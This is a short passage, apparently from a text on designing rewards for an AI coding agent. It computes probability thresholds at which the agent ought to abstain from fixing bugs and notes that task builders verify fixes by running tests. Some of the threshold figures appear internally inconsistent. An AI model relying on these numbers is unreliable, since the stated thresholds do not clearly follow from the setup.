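If the agent can fix 70 per cent of such bugs, it should abstain once P is above 0.41. If it can fix only 10 per cent, it should abstain once P is above 0.09, and so would not try to fix many bugs that are almost certainly still there. Deducting a point for wrongly abstaining would raise the second threshold to 0.52.

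To set rewards like these, the people who build the training tasks must know which bugs are really fixed, and they can find out by running tests. To build similar tasks about a living room, they would have to ask the family which things to leave alone.
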